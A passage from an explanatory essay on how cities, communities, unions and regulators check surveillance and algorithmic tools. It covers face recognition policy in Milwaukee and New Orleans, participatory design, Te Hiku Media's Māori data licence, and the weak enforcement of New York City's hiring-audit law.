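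A city council may not follow its privacy board's vote. San Diego's board recommended in 2023 that the city reject cameras and licence plate readers on its streetlights, and the council approved them that August. The council may have been right, since it also answers to residents who want more policing. Oakland's surveillance law is one of the strongest, but Pandey and Saxena (2026) report in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* that it exempts "exigent circumstances", and that the law's organisers saw at once that officials could use this exemption to avoid review.

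These laws can also miss technology that a city doesn't buy. In New Orleans, a non-profit called Project NOLA runs more than 200 cameras with face recognition. It sent officers live alerts when a camera matched someone to a watchlist. Agaro's *Project Dystopia* (2025) calls this a clear breach of the 2022 rules. The police chief paused the alerts in April 2025, after questions about whether they were legal, and asked the council to loosen the rules. In September the council postponed its decision, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). In Milwaukee, the company Biometrica offered police face recognition software in exchange for 2.5 million jail and booking photographs. A law that applies only when a city spends money would cover neither arrangement.

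Milwaukee also had one of the quickest results. Holmes (2026), in *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it*, describes a February 2026 hearing before the city's Fire and Police Commission. More than 60 residents came, and many spoke against facial recognition. Police leaders admitted that officers were still using it while a policy was being prepared. The American Civil Liberties Union had examined 16 cases that police presented as successes, and in a handful of them the police reports did not mention face recognition. Less than 24 hours after the hearing, the police chief banned the technology until the department had a policy.

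The commission could not have ordered the ban, because Wisconsin's legislature had taken away its power to make police policy. The chief acted under public pressure and can lift the ban in the same way. The police union said that restricting the technology could put residents in danger. The people at the hearing may not have been typical of the city's residents, since only about one in 9,000 attended.

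### Taking part in design

Hearings usually happen after a department has decided what it wants. Participatory design involves the people who will use or live with a system earlier, in deciding what it should do. It began in Scandinavia in the 1970s as a way to give workers influence over new machines. Pandey and Saxena recount that in one well-known project, UTOPIA, participation led to a legal agreement backed by a trade union. They argue that designers in North America adopted the workshops without the union backing.

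In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022), Mona Sloane and colleagues distinguish three things called participation. The first is work, as when people label pictures to prove they are human and improve a company's model without pay. The second is consultation, in which designers ask for opinions but make the decisions themselves. The third, participation as justice, requires lasting partnerships in which people share in the decisions. Sloane and her colleagues warn that companies can use the first two to look as if they are doing the third.

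Fernando Delgado and colleagues reviewed more than 80 papers on participatory AI in 2023 and found that most projects were consultative, according to Pandey and Saxena. In these projects, designers kept control and either treated people as sources of information or asked someone else to speak for them. Another study quotes the director of a public agency who said that sharing power "feels a little foreign".

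Pandey and Saxena blame this partly on paperwork. Suppose the city with the fraud software holds workshops for 120 claimants, and 70 of them say it should not buy the software. The city's report has spaces for attendance, comments on privacy and suggested changes to letters, but none for opposition to the purchase. The city records the 70 objections as "concerns" and can truthfully say that it consulted 120 people and made 15 changes.

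Pandey and Saxena support this explanation with an analysis of 22 documents about surveillance rules in Oakland, police cameras in Detroit and a tool that scores the risk of child maltreatment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They say a fully documented consultation in Detroit changed nothing. Tawana Petty, who had campaigned for years against face recognition there, described herself as "beyond exhausted". Pandey and Saxena chose these cases because each illustrates a different version of the problem, so we can't infer from the study how common the problem is. Officials may also ignore objections because they disagree with them, and a better form would not change that.

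Participation has sometimes led to official action. Residents of Pittsburgh worked with computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University on a system that combined air quality readings, images of smoke and residents' reports of bad smells. Parthasarathy and Katzman recount that the residents had struggled to get officials' attention because they couldn't produce enough data quickly. With the system's data, they got the federal environmental agency to agree to review a nearby factory. Later that year the factory's owner announced its closure but blamed a weak steel market, so it is safer to credit the project with the review than with the closure. These residents also chose the problem themselves, whereas claimants in the invented city would be commenting on a product that officials had picked.

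#### Is more democracy the answer?

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich rejects the idea that more people should take part in more decisions about AI. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), he argues that many uses of AI don't involve the kind of power that needs public approval, and that elected governments, courts and regulators already oversee those that do. He adds that participation takes time, which poorer people often can't spare, and that a majority can overlook or approve of serious wrongs.

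Demanding democracy doesn't settle who should decide whether a city uses benefit-fraud software. Most residents don't claim housing benefit, so if they all voted, they might well accept 700 needless investigations of other people. If only claimants voted, they would probably reject the software, even if it were cheap and accurate and found people who were stealing from the fund that pays them. The same problem arose in Milwaukee, where both the residents who packed the hearing and the legislature that had weakened the commission could call themselves democratic.

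His point about existing institutions is weaker when those institutions don't get to decide. Amsterdam tested its welfare software without giving elected councillors a vote, although doing so would not have required any new kind of participation. Claimants are a minority and can't easily opt out, so a right to appeal and a limit on the number of investigations may protect them better than taking part in a workshop.

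Some researchers try to improve participation by informing people first. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) describes a deliberation whose organisers prepared a briefing on live face recognition. The briefing covered what police hope to gain and how their choice of where to use the technology can burden marginalised communities, even if the software is unbiased. This lets people object to the use of a system as well as to its errors, but whoever writes the briefing has considerable influence over the discussion.

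### Community control of data

A community that holds data a developer needs can set conditions before anyone builds a model. Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster that belongs to five Māori iwi (tribes) in the far north of New Zealand, had decades of recordings of native speakers and wanted software to transcribe them. In 2018 it collected more than 300 hours of speech in ten days by holding a competition in which about 2,500 people read phrases aloud. It used the recordings to train its own speech recognition, which it says transcribes Māori with 92% accuracy.

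Te Hiku turned down a company that wanted to buy the recordings. It wrote a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship. Anyone who wants to use the data needs Te Hiku's permission, and the benefits must go to Māori. Because Te Hiku controls both the recordings and the model, it can choose which projects to support and withhold the data from a company that would sell Māori speakers products built from their own language.

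Māori experts had much less influence over a New Zealand government system, an identity check that used face recognition. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), which examines how organisations come to abandon algorithms, reports that the check had a 45% failure rate. Māori data specialists and ethicists accused the government of ignoring their requests to help improve it.

But a licence protects only the data its owner controls. OpenAI trained Whisper, the speech recognition model it released in 2022, on audio gathered from the internet, including nearly 1,400 hours listed in its paper as Māori. Te Hiku objected, but it could not withdraw recordings it had never held. The same limit applies to photographs of faces, since companies can find billions online and police take their own.

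Te Hiku also has to decide on behalf of people who may disagree. Some speakers might prefer to let a big company use the recordings if their phones would then understand Māori sooner. The five iwi that own Te Hiku can at least hold it to account, because they existed long before the data did. Black Americans whose photographs appear in a face dataset have no comparable body to negotiate for them, so someone would first have to create one.

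### Worker organisation

Workers can stop or change a system by refusing to build it or work with it. The clearest results come from contracts. Under the agreement the Writers Guild of America won in 2023, after a strike of nearly five months, Hollywood studios can't require writers to use AI and must tell them when material they receive is AI-generated. A writer who thinks a studio has broken these rules can bring a grievance, an option most participants in a design workshop don't have.

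Unions have also influenced legislation. PSC-CUNY, which represents staff at the City University of New York, says it worked with its state affiliate and lawmakers to draft amendments to a New York law on government use of AI. The amendments bar agencies from laying off current employees because certain duties have shifted to computers, and from using AI to weaken collective bargaining rights. This is the union's own account, and it covers what the law requires rather than how agencies have behaved since.

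Protests not backed by a contract have had less lasting effects. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let its deal with the Pentagon expire. Other companies took over the work, and in 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons.

Unions speak for their members, who are often not the people a system judges. A call-centre union could bargain over software that ranks employees for promotion, but people applying for their first job there don't belong to it. Many American unions also excluded Black workers well into the twentieth century. In Milwaukee, the police union wanted to keep face recognition. Worker organisation is a good way to protect data workers like those at Sama, but it can't replace giving applicants, claimants or suspects a say.

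### New York's duty to audit

Supporters of measurement have a tested alternative to these changes, which is to make employers check their tools. New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, post a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor calculates impact ratios, the ratios of selection rates used in the four-fifths rule. The law doesn't require any particular ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

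For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. We can't tell how many of the others broke New York City's Local Law 144, because it applies only if a tool's score is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor or overrides other conclusions, and employers judge this for themselves. A firm that interviews whoever gets the top 50 scores needs an audit. Another firm can use the same software without one if it says its recruiters give the score slightly less weight than work experience, and applicants can't check how either firm uses the score.

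Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent more than a year looking for every published audit. By November 2024 they had found 116, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Of these audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below four-fifths. In the earlier study, 96% of the 386 ratios collected were above that level. These figures are compatible because one audit contains many ratios. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below four-fifths, an audit with 18 ratios would have a 52% chance of including at least one that low.

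The audits often left out the information a reader would need most. In 83% of them, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several these applicants outnumbered the rest. If n people in a group applied, s of them passed and x applicants gave no race, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere in this range:

s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

For example, suppose 50 of 100 White applicants and 20 of 40 Black applicants pass, and another 40 people don't state their race. The published impact ratio is 1. If those 40 people were all Black and all failed, the Black selection rate would be 20 out of 80, and the ratio would be 0.5. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that, under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios they could check might be below four-fifths. The share fell to 28% when they assumed the missing applicants had the same racial mix as the others.

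Other audits had little to do with how employers used the tools. Because the rules allow pooled data, a company can post an audit that includes data on few or none of its own applicants. About 16% of the reports used test data, and at least one auditor had made up applicants' scores with a random number generator. Parthasarathy and Katzman predict that vendors will look for lenient auditors, and that auditors will find it hard to be strict when they depend on vendors for business. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that gave tools a "pass" but had never published a "fail".

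The city did little to correct this. In June 2025 the department's commissioner told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law and few complaints (Mayuga, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). The state comptroller's audit that December pointed to one possible reason for the lack of complaints. When auditors called the city's hotline about hiring software, 75% of their calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

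The city's oversight of its own AI has a similar weakness. It relies on agencies to disclose which tools they use, according to a later review by the comptroller, reported in City & State (2026).

Enforcement may now improve. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, and since January 2026 it has had a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more staff and money. In November the law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to list their hiring tools before the department asks about them. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. But *Null Compliance* points out that publishing a bad audit might expose a company to a discrimination suit that costs far more, so some employers may still prefer to publish nothing.

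The power approach explains this record well. The employer decides whether the law applies to it and hires the auditor, while the applicant has no right to sue under the law or to insist on a human review. Fixing that would mostly mean changing who controls the audits. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to submit their audits to the enforcement agency, which would publish them all in one place and stop companies from overwriting old results. Even under the weak version of the law, however, the public could see ratios below four-fifths for dozens of tools, figures that no hearing or design workshop could have produced.

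### Tested measures and proposals

Bans and organised refusals are the best-supported ways to change a decision, at least for a while. The Brooklyn tenants kept their keys, and Milwaukee's police stopped using face recognition. There is much less evidence on whether these decisions leave people better off. Researchers could compare wrongful stops and unsolved crimes in cities with and without bans, before and after each ban began.

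Laws that require police to get council approval are harder to judge, because police may quietly drop a request they expect to lose. Council votes don't include these dropped requests, so it would help to count withdrawn plans too. Union contracts can be enforced, but so far they mostly protect the people who signed them. Te Hiku has shown that a community can build a working system on its own terms, but we can't tell from one success with a language whether this approach would suit welfare records or images of faces.

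Local Law 144 has been studied more closely than any of these, and it did not work well in its first two years. Audits with a public archive and a capable regulator are a promising fix that New York has not fully tried. A binding veto for people subject to a welfare system's assessments is further off. Amsterdam asked its benefit recipients for advice and then overruled them, and none of the American cities described here has given claimants even an advisory role in decisions about fraud software.
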